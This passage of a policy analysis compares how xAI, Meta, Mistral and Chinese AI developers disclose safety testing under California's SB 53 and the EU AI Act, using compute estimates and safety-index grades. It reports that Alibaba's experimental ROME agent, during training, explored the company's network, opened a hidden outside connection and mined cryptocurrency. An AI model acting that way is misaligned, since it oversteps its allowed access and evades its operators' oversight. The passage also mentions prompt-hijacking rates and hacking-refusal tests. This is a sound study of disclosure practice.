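| MASK, lies under pressure | 43% | 71.9% | 49% | 27% | 0.67%, new scoring | 1.90%, new scoring |
| Version tested | Deployed versions | Final; near-final for weapons and hacking | Deployed modes | Final; early version for outside testers | Final | Final; unrestricted version for outside testers |
| Outside safety testing | Hacking; conclusion only | None mentioned | None mentioned | Refusals and deception; no findings | None mentioned | Hacking; conclusion only |
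| Main gap | Testers' names and results | Outside tests | Outside tests | Rate of restricted answers | Link to the framework | Numerical thresholds |

(The figures for Grok 4 are for the developer interface, and those for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 are for the reasoning and single-agent modes. xAI removed safeguards for its capability tests, with the doubt about Grok 4.5 already described.)

The drop in the lying rate from 27% to under 1% is weak evidence that the model became more honest. With Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting a false answer as a lie when the model was obviously playing a role. That change may be sensible, but readers can't tell how much of the drop came from it.

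xAI stopped reporting AgentHarm and AgentDojo right after its worst results on them. It may have had a good reason to replace them, and it added its own hacking and jailbreak tests. But it sells Grok 4.5 mainly as an agent that works through long tasks by itself, reading files and web pages along the way, and such an agent is especially exposed to planted instructions. xAI also stopped reporting the sabotage scenarios and the manipulation test, although its June framework lists loss of control and manipulation among the company's four main risks.

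Even so, xAI reports much more than it did for Grok 3. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no xAI results in any of its four areas of dangerous capability. The Grok 4.6 card gives numerical results for three of them: weapons, cyberattacks and automating AI research. For the fourth, scheming, it includes only tests of honesty and flattery, less than xAI reported in April.

xAI presents its results on automating AI research as a selling point. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven, three of which xAI now uses in its public chat service. Anthropic and OpenAI treat this kind of ability partly as a risk, because a model that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to notice problems. xAI's card doesn't discuss this risk.

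xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, despite all the new documents. The fall is weak evidence against the claim that the laws added information, because a ranking depends on what competitors do, and the index gives credit for much besides published tests. But a company can also become more transparent, for instance by disclosing a 33% hijacking rate, without becoming any safer, so the fall is a good reason not to treat the number of documents as a measure of safety.

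### Training data and the suit against AB 2013

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In early 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case was pending.

xAI meanwhile published a disclosure under the same law, at the end of its December framework. It reveals very little. xAI states that its datasets contain between trillions and tens of trillions of tokens, that it bought or licensed some of them, and that they may incidentally include personal information. It names no dataset, and its main description repeats a sentence from the Grok 4 card almost word for word. The most useful new facts are the approximate dates when training began, such as September 2024 for Grok 4. If a court accepts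 this as compliance, the law will cost xAI hardly any secrets.

The EU's version looks more thorough. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which xAI updated for Grok 4.6, follows the Commission's template. It gives the date the model reached the EU market and the address of a representative in Estonia. It discloses that xAI trained on posts from X, conversations with Grok and output from Grok 4.3, and that the text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens.

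But xAI left the most informative fields vague. In the field for the names of large public datasets, xAI wrote that its main source was publicly available material from the internet. For the most heavily used web domains, it described a mix of educational, government and document-sharing sites and named only X. A newspaper still can't find out whether xAI used its articles. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, so its response to this summary will show whether a partly completed form is enough.

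The summary also gives outsiders a rough way to judge which laws apply. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. If the model used all of them for every token, then training on 10 trillion tokens would take:

6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is just under California's threshold, and any further training data could put it over. If the model is a mixture of experts, as many large models are, the true figure could be several times lower. The EU's threshold is much lower than California's, and a model with 167 billion active parameters would reach it with the same amount of data. Grok 4.6 is therefore probably a systemic-risk model in the EU, but its status in California is uncertain.

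### How much the laws explain

The August 2025 card came out more than a month before California's governor signed SB 53, so that law almost certainly didn't cause it. Public criticism and the EU are both plausible causes. The AI Act's duties began 18 days before the date on the card, xAI had just signed the Code's safety chapter, and xAI mentioned having customers in the EU. But Grok 4 was already on the market when those duties began, which gave xAI until August 2027 to comply for that model, and the Act didn't require a public card. Critics had been asking for such a card for six weeks. Criticism is probably the better explanation for the card, though the Code likely influenced the policy that came with it.

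The evidence that the laws had an effect is stronger from December onwards. xAI cited SB 53 in its framework, and in April it added a list of facts that matches the statute and whose absence few readers would have noticed. The EU training summary is the clearest case, because a company would have no other reason to use that format and name a representative in Tallinn.

xAI was already publishing scores on virology, hacking and honesty before either SB 53 or the EU's enforcement powers took effect, and some of its later model cards include fewer of these scores than the earlier ones. The laws seem to have led xAI to add formal documents and basic facts, and may have discouraged it from going back to publishing nothing, but there is little sign that they improved the safety testing it reports.

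A comparison with DeepSeek fits that last possibility. SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover DeepSeek, which had no dangerous-capability results for R1 in 2025 and none in its V4 report in 2026. xAI also started with none but now publishes them regularly. However, the two companies differ in many ways besides the law. xAI sells to large American businesses, which may ask for safety documents before they buy, and its parent company listed its shares in June 2026.

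### Meta

Meta started slightly ahead of xAI, because it already had a safety framework and published a model card with Llama 4, though the card did not include dangerous-capability results.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's Code of Practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act itself.

Since then Meta has updated its framework and published safety documents for two new models, Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Glimmer in August. Testing before release matters more for Muse Glimmer because it is an open-weight model, which Meta can't recall if a serious problem is found later.

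The timing is consistent with SB 53 having had an effect. Meta far exceeds the law's revenue threshold, so it would have had to publish a report on either model if it had used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Meta refused to sign the Code, so the Code's commitments can't explain the change as they could for xAI. But Meta had a framework before SB 53 existed, and it could have decided to document its models better after the criticism of Llama 4. The evidence that the law had an effect is therefore weaker for Meta than for xAI, which stated in its framework that it was complying with California's law.

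## What changed at Mistral and other European developers

Mistral, the leading AI developer in the EU, signed the Code but still had no public safety framework in June 2026. Meta, by contrast, published more about safety despite rejecting the Code. The online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha as prominent European signatories. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies in its July 2026 safety index, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

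A company can sign the Code and still publish almost nothing about safety. Mistral may have published little because it filed its documents with the AI Office, because its models don't count as having systemic risk, or because it hasn't complied yet. Its publications give some evidence for each explanation.

### Medium 3.5

Mistral supplied little safety information before the duties began. Microsoft's catalogue page for a 2024 model, *Mistral Large 24.11*, has headings for safety evaluations, known limitations and a public data summary. Under each, Microsoft says the provider has not supplied the information. The table shows what Mistral published with two later flagship models, in the Medium 3.5 model card and the Large 4 announcements.

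| | Medium 3.5 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2026 | Preview on 6 October 2026, weights on 29 October |
| Parameters | 128 billion, all active | 1 trillion, about 50 billion active |
| Capability results | Coding, mathematics, following instructions | Coding, cybersecurity, finance, law |
| Safety results | None | Refusal of malicious hacking requests |
| Outside safety testing | None mentioned | Cybersecurity companies, other partners and state authorities |
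| Training data | Not described | More than 160 languages |

Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 includes recommended settings, long passages of code for running the model, and an example prompt asking for advice on a video game battle, but no safety results. Mistral did release the model's weights, unlike those of Medium 3, so outsiders can test it themselves. The card shows about 91,000 downloads in one month. No law required Mistral to release the weights, so doing so was probably a business decision.

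The licence for Medium 3.5 affects Mistral's obligations under the AI Act. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5* reports that Mistral replaced Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, with a modified MIT licence. Mistral calls the new licence open-source, but it makes exceptions for companies with large revenue. Because those companies can't use the model freely, Medium 3.5 probably doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. Mistral would then have to give documentation to the AI Office and its customers, but not to the public.

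Mistral has set 31 October 2026 as the deprecation date for Medium 3.5 and directs customers to Large 4 (Mistral, 2026). Downloaded copies will keep working, so the model's missing safety results will matter beyond the six months Mistral promoted it.

### Large 4 and hacking

Mistral launched the Large 4 preview two months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Mistral said that cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities were testing the model for weaknesses before it released the weights, using a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

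Three weeks later Mistral released the weights of an improved version and reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious hacking requests from three public test sets. The preview had refused 95%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 94% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 51%. Mistral also quoted Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, which had found that Large 4 detects security flaws about as well as other leading models and at an attractive cost. Booz Allen's finding is useful to buyers, but it doesn't show whether testers found the model dangerous.

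Refusals are a limited safeguard for an open-weight model. Large 4 still complied with about one malicious request in 29, and an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. Mistral also can't stop someone who downloads the weights from fine-tuning the model to refuse less.

Mistral's benchmark scores are more informative about the danger, although the company presents them as selling points. The Large 4 preview solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. xAI, which used Cybench as a safety test, reported 53% for Grok 4.20, though the two companies may have run the test differently. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that some customers already use the model for automated penetration testing, in which agents look for ways into the customer's own applications. An attacker could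 use similar agents to break into other people's applications.

In its announcement of the Large 4 preview, Mistral argued that refusals can be dangerous because "losing access to a capability mid-incident can itself become a critical security risk". Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and closed models may refuse to help. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the Large 4 preview scored 82% on one test of finding, reproducing and patching flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%. The GPT and Claude models had both declined some tasks. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly trick closed models into helping them, so refusals hold back defenders more than attackers.

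This is a good argument for giving defenders a capable model, but a weaker one for giving the same model to everyone, because a company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks and ban the accounts responsible. Large 4 might still help defenders more than attackers overall, but Mistral would need to compare the two effects to show it, and readers would expect to find that comparison in a published risk assessment. The argument also doesn't apply to biological weapons, where a defender rarely needs a model to produce the threat first.

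### Mistral's reviewers and its view of regulation

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Mistral an F in five of six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks, and a D- for information sharing, which includes credit for signing the Code. Mistral's overall score was 0.33 out of 4.3, below DeepSeek's 0.47. The Institute urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It also said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, sometimes dismiss them, and offer no strategy for keeping control of such systems.

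Some of this reflects the Institute's own priorities. One of the six areas is existential safety, meaning how a company plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and six of the nine companies got an F for it. Mistral also didn't answer the Institute's survey, while five other companies did. But the missing framework is a clearer failing, because Mistral had promised one in Seoul.

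In the Large 4 announcements, which came after the index, Mistral does discuss the risk of cyberattacks, but its main concern is who controls the model. It wants organisations to run security work "under their own policies", without depending on a provider that might refuse or withdraw access. A safety framework must instead specify how dangerous a model would have to be before Mistral withheld the weights.

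Mistral treats European regulation partly as a selling point. It promises a version of Large 4 that it will operate in Europe "under European law" and independently of other digital service providers. In its policy playbook, *European AI*, Mistral asks governments to "simplify administrative procedures", but the request is part of a plan to attract skilled workers and is little evidence of what the company thinks about safety reporting.

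### Mistral's AI Act pages

Mistral keeps its AI Act information in the AI Governance section of its online Legal Center. On the September 2026 version of the landing page, Mistral stressed "transparency, trust, and clarity", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The most useful pages cover individual model families and give each model's release date and legal classification.

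Mistral's page for Large 3, a model released in December 2025, links to a compressed file labelled as the latest documentation. The page for the Medium family had no such link in May 2026, shortly after Medium 3.5 came out.

Release dates may explain the difference. Mistral lists Medium 3.5 as a version of Medium 3.0, which it released on 7 May 2025, before the AI Act's duties began. Mistral could therefore argue that Medium 3.5 is legally the same model and that it has until August 2027 to document it. Large 3 had to comply from its release.

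The argument works only if the two Medium models came from the same training run. Mistral never disclosed the size of Medium 3.0, so outsiders can't check whether it also had 128 billion parameters. Mistral trained at least the image-processing component of Medium 3.5 from scratch. If it also retrained the main language model after August 2025, the shared product name wouldn't postpone the deadline.

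The label on the Large 3 file doesn't show whether it includes the required summary of training content. Mistral has been unusually firm about keeping its training data secret. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of the research for the 2025 Transparency Index, quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral scored zero on every indicator about training data. The exhaustive search for summaries in January 2026, six weeks after Large 3 came out, found none from a major provider. Either Mistral hadn't published a summary by then or the researchers couldn't find it, in which case it would be of little use to a newspaper or novelist.

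Mistral advertises a "clear lineage from inception to release" for Large 4. In the announcements, this seems to mean that Mistral trained the model from scratch on its own European infrastructure, which is far less information than the Commission's template requires.

Mistral also has a trust centre that offers security audit reports on request, according to Europe Alternatives' directory page *Mistral AI*. These audits help customers judge whether Mistral protects their data, but don't cover whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

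### Whether Mistral's models have systemic risk

Mistral classifies both Large 3 and Medium 3.5 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. If the label means that neither model has systemic risk, Mistral doesn't have to provide a Model Report for either. But every model with systemic risk is also a general-purpose model, so Mistral may be using the broader term without ruling out systemic risk.

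The size of Medium 3.5 makes the narrower reading doubtful. The model uses all 128 billion of its parameters for every token, so under the six-times rule it reaches the EU threshold at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.28 × 10^11) = 1.3 × 10^13, or 13 trillion tokens

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta each used more data than that for the models whose compute can be estimated. Training Medium 3.5 on the 22 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Maverick would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Mistral hasn't disclosed its own figure, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* lists the amount of image data as undisclosed. Medium 3.5 could still be below the threshold, but only if Mistral used less data than is now usual.

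Large 4 needs about 34 trillion tokens to reach the same threshold, because it uses fewer parameters at a time. Its training compute can also be estimated from its hardware, 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip carried out 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed at a common level of precision, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days. At half that speed, it would take two months. A developer could easily spend longer than that on its largest model, so Large 4 is probably over the EU's threshold. Reaching California's threshold would take the same cluster about 300 days at the higher speed, so SB 53 probably doesn't cover Mistral.

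Mistral could tell the Commission that Large 4 isn't among the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware reports that at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than the preview on a general capability index. However, Mistral has also called Large 4 "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity", which would make that argument harder to defend to the AI Office.

### Which explanation fits best

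The most likely explanation for Medium 3.5 is that Mistral believes it isn't yet required to publish anything, either because it dates the model to May 2025 or because it doesn't consider the model a systemic risk. Neither reason is very convincing for Large 4, a new model that Mistral released after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral should have given the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report, but outsiders can't confirm that it did. Officials have to keep even the ordinary technical documentation confidential, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the copy of the Code published by the law firm Sidley. The Commission's list of systemic-risk models would help outsiders check, as would the criteria for choosing independent evaluators that most signatories with such models must publish.

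Filing a Model Report would also make it harder for a company to cite the work involved as a reason for not publishing a system card. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies give to the AI Office, so a company that has filed one has already done most of that work.

The evidence that Mistral has failed to comply is strongest on training data, because the law requires a published summary and filing one privately isn't enough. The evidence is much weaker on safety, because the Code may let Mistral keep its framework private. The Institute's finding therefore doesn't show that Mistral broke the law.

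Comparing Mistral with xAI suggests that the Code alone does little to make companies publish. Both accepted its safety chapter, and both had published little about risk in 2025. xAI has since released two versions of a framework and a series of model cards, while Mistral had no public framework a year after the Code appeared. One difference is that xAI wrote its December framework to comply with SB 53, which requires publication. This contrast is what one would expect if a duty to publish informs readers more than a duty to file with regulators, but two companies can't prove it, and xAI also faced more public criticism.

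### Smaller European developers

Other European developers work at a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranked Mistral's Large 4 preview as the best model from outside the United States and China, and therefore ahead of every other European model. In Germany, Aleph Alpha makes language models and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, which can also count as general-purpose models.

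A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 3.4 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to count as a general-purpose model but only a thirtieth of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer does not have to produce a safety framework or Model Report, so the absence of either would not suggest non-compliance. Readers checking a company of this size can look for its summary of training content instead.

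## What Chinese developers publish and why the laws have changed little

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are in much the same legal position as Mistral. The AI Act covers the models they offer in the EU, but SB 53 probably doesn't cover the companies. By June 2026, none of the three had published a safety framework. Chinese law also requires developers to assess the security of a public AI service and file documents with the state before launching it.

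The table covers eight Chinese developers. The entries for the first three come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Neither that index nor the 2025 Transparency Index covers the other five, so a company marked "not assessed" may still have published something. The last-column entries for those five follow METR's list of frameworks as of December 2025.

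| Developer and flagship | Weights | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testing before release | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4 | Open | None | None mentioned | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | None | None mentioned | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Open | One hacking score, outside any risk assessment | None, by its own account | None |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Open release planned | Not assessed | Not assessed | None listed |
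| MiniMax | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | None, despite promising one |
| ByteDance | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | None listed |
| Tencent | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | None listed |
| Xiaomi | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | None listed |

### DeepSeek

The Future of Life Institute's latest index covers five areas of dangerous capability, the four used in July 2025 plus manipulation. The institute found no results for DeepSeek's V4 in any of them. It also found no trials with human participants, no outside testing and no bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

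A lack of testing capacity doesn't explain this. For V4, DeepSeek wrote 30 difficult office tasks covering 13 industries and asked human annotators to compare the model's work with Claude Opus 4.6's in a blind test. V4-Pro did at least as well as Opus in 63% of the comparisons. A company that can organise such a comparison could also hire a few virologists to check whether the model gives dangerous laboratory advice.

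DeepSeek ran one test that resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation. It collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30. The work included fixing bugs and adding features, some of it in software for training AI models. V4-Pro completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI used similar material, including 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, to assess whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI development enough to be dangerous. It compared the results with a threshold in its safety framework. DeepSeek presented its test as evidence that V4-Pro is a good coding assistant, so readers have a relevant number but don't know what score the company would consider worrying.

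DeepSeek has also been hard for outsiders to reach. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet, containing more than a million records, including users' conversations. According to the Future of Life Institute, the researchers couldn't find a security contact, so they emailed many addresses and guessed at LinkedIn profiles. Somebody secured the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to provide seven basic pieces of information, including a way to contact them.

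### Alibaba

Alibaba releases the weights of smaller Qwen models but not of its flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max. Outsiders can test the flagship only through a service that Alibaba controls, which makes its missing safety results a bigger problem than V4's. Without open weights, the model does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, so Alibaba needs technical documentation and a representative in the EU if it offers the model there.

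The Future of Life Institute nevertheless credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' misalignment, meaning their tendency to pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The main example is ROME, an experimental agent with 30 billion parameters. During a routine training run, ROME began exploring Alibaba's internal network without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and diverted some of the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency.

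Alibaba's firewall detected the activity before the research team did, flagging a burst of suspicious outgoing traffic that repeatedly coincided with particular stages of training. The researchers described the episode in a 2025 paper on their system for training agents, and one of the Institute's reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly.

This disclosure is valuable because ROME misbehaved on a real network, whereas benchmarks for misalignment usually use artificial scenarios, which a model may recognize as tests. The paper also gives other developers a specific warning about what to monitor during training.

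But ROME isn't Alibaba's flagship, and customers can't tell from the paper whether Qwen 3.5 Max would behave the same way. Neither law is likely to have prompted the disclosure. ROME would fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk even if Alibaba had trained all 30 billion parameters on the 36 trillion tokens it used for Qwen 3. The researchers probably published the episode because it was an interesting result.

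### Z.ai

Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. It told the Institute that it had not commissioned any outside safety testing of GLM-5 before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have arranged such tests without disclosing them. The Institute also records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, so Z.ai seems to have run some evaluations, but the Institute found no details of them.

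Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, the hacking test that xAI later used for Grok 4.5. The Institute doesn't count this as risk assessment, because Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion about danger. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% five months later, so GLM-5 was probably much less capable at hacking, though the two companies may have run the test differently. Z.ai could have used its score to argue that GLM-5 posed little risk.

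*GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026), Z.ai's technical report on the model, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as its first reference, so the team certainly knew what a system card looks like. The report also thanks Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, two American services that run the model for customers. Z.ai's safety practices therefore matter to many businesses outside China, including some that may never deal with Z.ai directly.

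The Institute now agrees with METR that Z.ai has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. It still considers Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and credits it with building safety research into its products and making some preparations for incidents.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Z.ai's grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F, and Alibaba's and DeepSeek's grades fell from D to F. The grading panel had changed slightly, so stricter marking may explain part of the fall. Even so, the grades would probably have risen if the companies had begun publishing substantial safety results after the AI Act's duties took effect.

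### Moonshot and the companies nobody assessed

Moonshot, a start-up backed by Alibaba, released three models in the first seven months of 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a paper on authorship identification, dates Kimi K2.5 to 27 January, K2.6 to 20 April and K3 to 16 July.

Moonshot's K3 makes it harder to argue that Chinese models are too far behind the frontier to need careful testing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares investors' responses to R1 and K3, reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the best models at release. K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark of professional work and second to Claude Fable 5 on another. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

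K3 is probably large enough to count as a systemic-risk model in the EU, and Moonshot could hardly argue to the Commission that it isn't among the most advanced models. If K3 used the same share of its parameters for each token as V4-Pro, about 3%, and was trained on the same amount of data, its training took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Reaching California's threshold would have taken about six times as many.

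The lack of outside assessments also weakens the evidence about the other companies. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi are large businesses with big research budgets. In November 2024, Anthropic's Jack Clark described Tencent's Hunyuan model as world class by some measures.

### Filing with the Chinese state

China regulates AI through several kinds of rules, some of which are compulsory and some voluntary. The Future of Life Institute summarises them so that its reviewers can judge Chinese companies in context. The most important are national laws and ministry rules, including the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services of 2023. Together, these rules require companies to:

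- assess the security of a service before launch
- file information about its algorithms with the authorities
- keep records of where the training data came from
- make the model refuse certain requests
- label AI-generated content

A technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to carry out the security assessment. It is officially voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they decide whether a company has complied with the compulsory rules. The authorities can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspend a service or remove it from app stores, and serious cases can lead to prison.

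Developers must satisfy officials with these filings but don't have to inform the public, and the rules mainly concern content, data and users' rights. According to the Institute's summary, no binding national rule explicitly addresses the severe risks of frontier AI or specifies how companies should assess them. A company could therefore pass its security assessment without finding out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

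A local regulation in Shenzhen requires an assessment of high-risk AI before use but doesn't specify the risks. It also doesn't apply to the three companies' flagship models, because Z.ai is based in Beijing and the other two in Zhejiang province.

Future rules may go further. A draft standard from Shanghai lists several dangerous abilities, including helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, deceiving people and self-replication. Under it, a developer would set up an evaluation committee, decide what to test, run the tests and write a report with numerical results. But the draft's more detailed provisions cover only cyberattacks, such as writing malicious code, cracking passwords and sending phishing emails. If China adopted the draft nationally in this form, developers would have to test their models' hacking abilities much more carefully than their abilities in virology.

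The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national policy document, is broader. It recommends regular testing for loss of control, and safeguards against misuse in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related fields. It creates no legal duties, but Chinese companies often follow such guidance early because it can affect their access to subsidies and government contracts.

### The commitments of December 2024

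Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. This official backing gives the commitments more weight than a purely private pledge would have.

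The signatories promised to search for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up safety teams. Much of the wording resembles the Seoul commitments, and Singer thinks the drafters based the text on them. The Chinese version has more about protecting data and infrastructure and includes a promise about the safety of open-source models.

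The main difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, the thresholds for intolerable risk, while the Chinese commitments give them much less attention. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen red lines as too restrictive because it wanted AI to help the economy after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

DeepSeek's lack of a safety framework therefore doesn't clearly break its promise. Its record on openness is weaker. It admits that V4 sometimes makes trivial mistakes and misreads vague instructions, but it hasn't published results from any search for severe threats. It may have run one privately.

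In January 2025, before the Paris summit, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks. Nearly a year and a half later, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still hadn't published one. A Future of Life Institute reviewer called the safety commitments of companies without frameworks "generic and used only as a reference".

The commitments could still foreshadow regulation. The same industry alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer reports that these became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, Chinese companies may eventually be legally required to test for severe risks, though not necessarily to publish the results.

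### Whether Chinese regulation explains the lack of public reports

The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with the state instead. A company that needs official approval to operate has a much stronger reason to satisfy regulators than to write a report for foreign readers. A public report could even cause trouble at home if it revealed a problem missing from the company's filing.

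The labelling of AI-generated content gives this explanation some support. A national standard requires companies in China to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and the government has acted against companies that don't. The Institute lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as marking their text because the law requires it, not because it tested each product. It found no such marks on text from Anthropic, xAI or Mistral. Still, Chinese companies appear to do more than some Western competitors when their own government requires it, so they would probably publish safety results if Chinese law required them to.

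Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the Institute found the same gaps in the record of Mistral, which doesn't depend on a Chinese regulator. For Mistral Large 3, the index lists no results in any of the five areas of dangerous capability, no outside testing and no bug bounty. Something Mistral shares with the Chinese companies may matter more than Chinese law.

Open weights may explain why some developers publish little safety documentation, since outsiders can test a downloaded model themselves. But Alibaba's flagship is closed, and Meta published safety documents for its open-weight Muse Glimmer. Another possible explanation is that companies behind the frontier see less need for testing, as DeepSeek and Mistral may have in early 2026. SB 53's scope also fits the pattern, since the law probably doesn't cover Mistral or the Chinese companies. There are too few companies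 to separate these explanations with any confidence.

People outside China have no documentation of severe risks. Chinese regulators can suspend a chatbot or remove it from an app store, but neither step affects a copy of V4 or GLM-5 that someone has downloaded in Germany. The Future of Life Institute found that both models lack safeguards designed to survive tampering. A user could therefore train away the refusals that Chinese rules require, and a security assessment filed in Beijing would not help German authorities judge what the altered model can do.

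The Institute's reviewers also criticize companies for leaving the most serious risks entirely to the government, calling this "complete passivity". The criticism is reasonable, since the government hasn't yet made binding rules on those risks. But the Institute gives all three companies the same recommendations, word for word, so the criticism is better evidence about the Chinese system than about any one company's safety work.

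Like China, the EU relies on developers filing documents with officials, so a Chinese developer that complied fully with both Chinese and EU law might still publish nothing except a summary of its training data. But the EU requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to assess severe risks, while China's binding rules don't require this.

### Companies the laws miss and companies they reach

The four tests of a law's effect give little sign that either law has changed what DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai publishes about safety. Neither law specifically required the ROME paper or GLM-5's hacking score, and similar material had long appeared in research papers and technical reports, though both came out after August 2025, late enough that the laws could have affected them. DeepSeek doesn't mention the AI Act or SB 53 in the V4 report's summary, table of contents or conclusion, where a company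 would probably announce compliance.

Comparing DeepSeek with xAI is more informative. If competition or public pressure on the whole industry had led xAI to start publishing dangerous-capability results, DeepSeek might have changed a little too. Its lack of change is consistent with SB 53 having influenced xAI, although xAI published its first results before California's governor signed the law.

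The table shows, for each duty, which companies the law probably doesn't cover and which may be ignoring it.

| Duty | Chinese developers it probably covers | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework and transparency report | Perhaps none; Alibaba is the least certain | No framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai by June 2026 |
| AI Act, summary of training content | Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU | No summary from any major provider in January 2026 |
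| AI Act, technical documentation and EU representative | Alibaba, for its closed flagship; any company whose model has systemic risk | Little, because the documentation goes to officials and customers |
| AI Act, assessment of systemic risk | Probably Moonshot; possibly DeepSeek | Little, because the assessment goes to officials |

The developers that haven't published frameworks are probably not violating SB 53. Alibaba is the least certain case, because it already meets the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer and a single large enough training run would make it one.

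The missing safety reports don't show a breach of EU law either. No company based outside Europe and the United States in the 2025 Transparency Index had signed the Code of Practice, so DeepSeek and Alibaba had not accepted its commitments on frameworks and Model Reports. Companies that haven't signed can also deal with the Commission privately, so Moonshot may have sent the AI Office a thorough assessment of K3 or nothing at all.

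Every provider must, however, publish a summary of its training content online. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no such summary from any major provider. Those that had offered new models in the EU had no obvious excuse for not publishing one.

That search came before V4, GLM-5 and K3, so it can't show whether their developers have complied. Some companies may also have more time to comply. Moonshot released a version of Kimi K2 on 4 September 2025, a month after the duties began. If it was an update of a model already on the EU market, Moonshot could argue that it has until August 2027. That argument would be much harder to make for K3 if Moonshot trained it from scratch, as seems likely.

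Writing a training data summary shouldn't be difficult for these companies, since they would mainly have to put information they already have into the EU's template. Chinese rules already require them to keep records of where their training data came from, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all state in their privacy policies that they use people's conversations to improve their models. Secrecy about data sources, or doubt that the EU would act against the companies, therefore explains a missing summary better than the work involved does.

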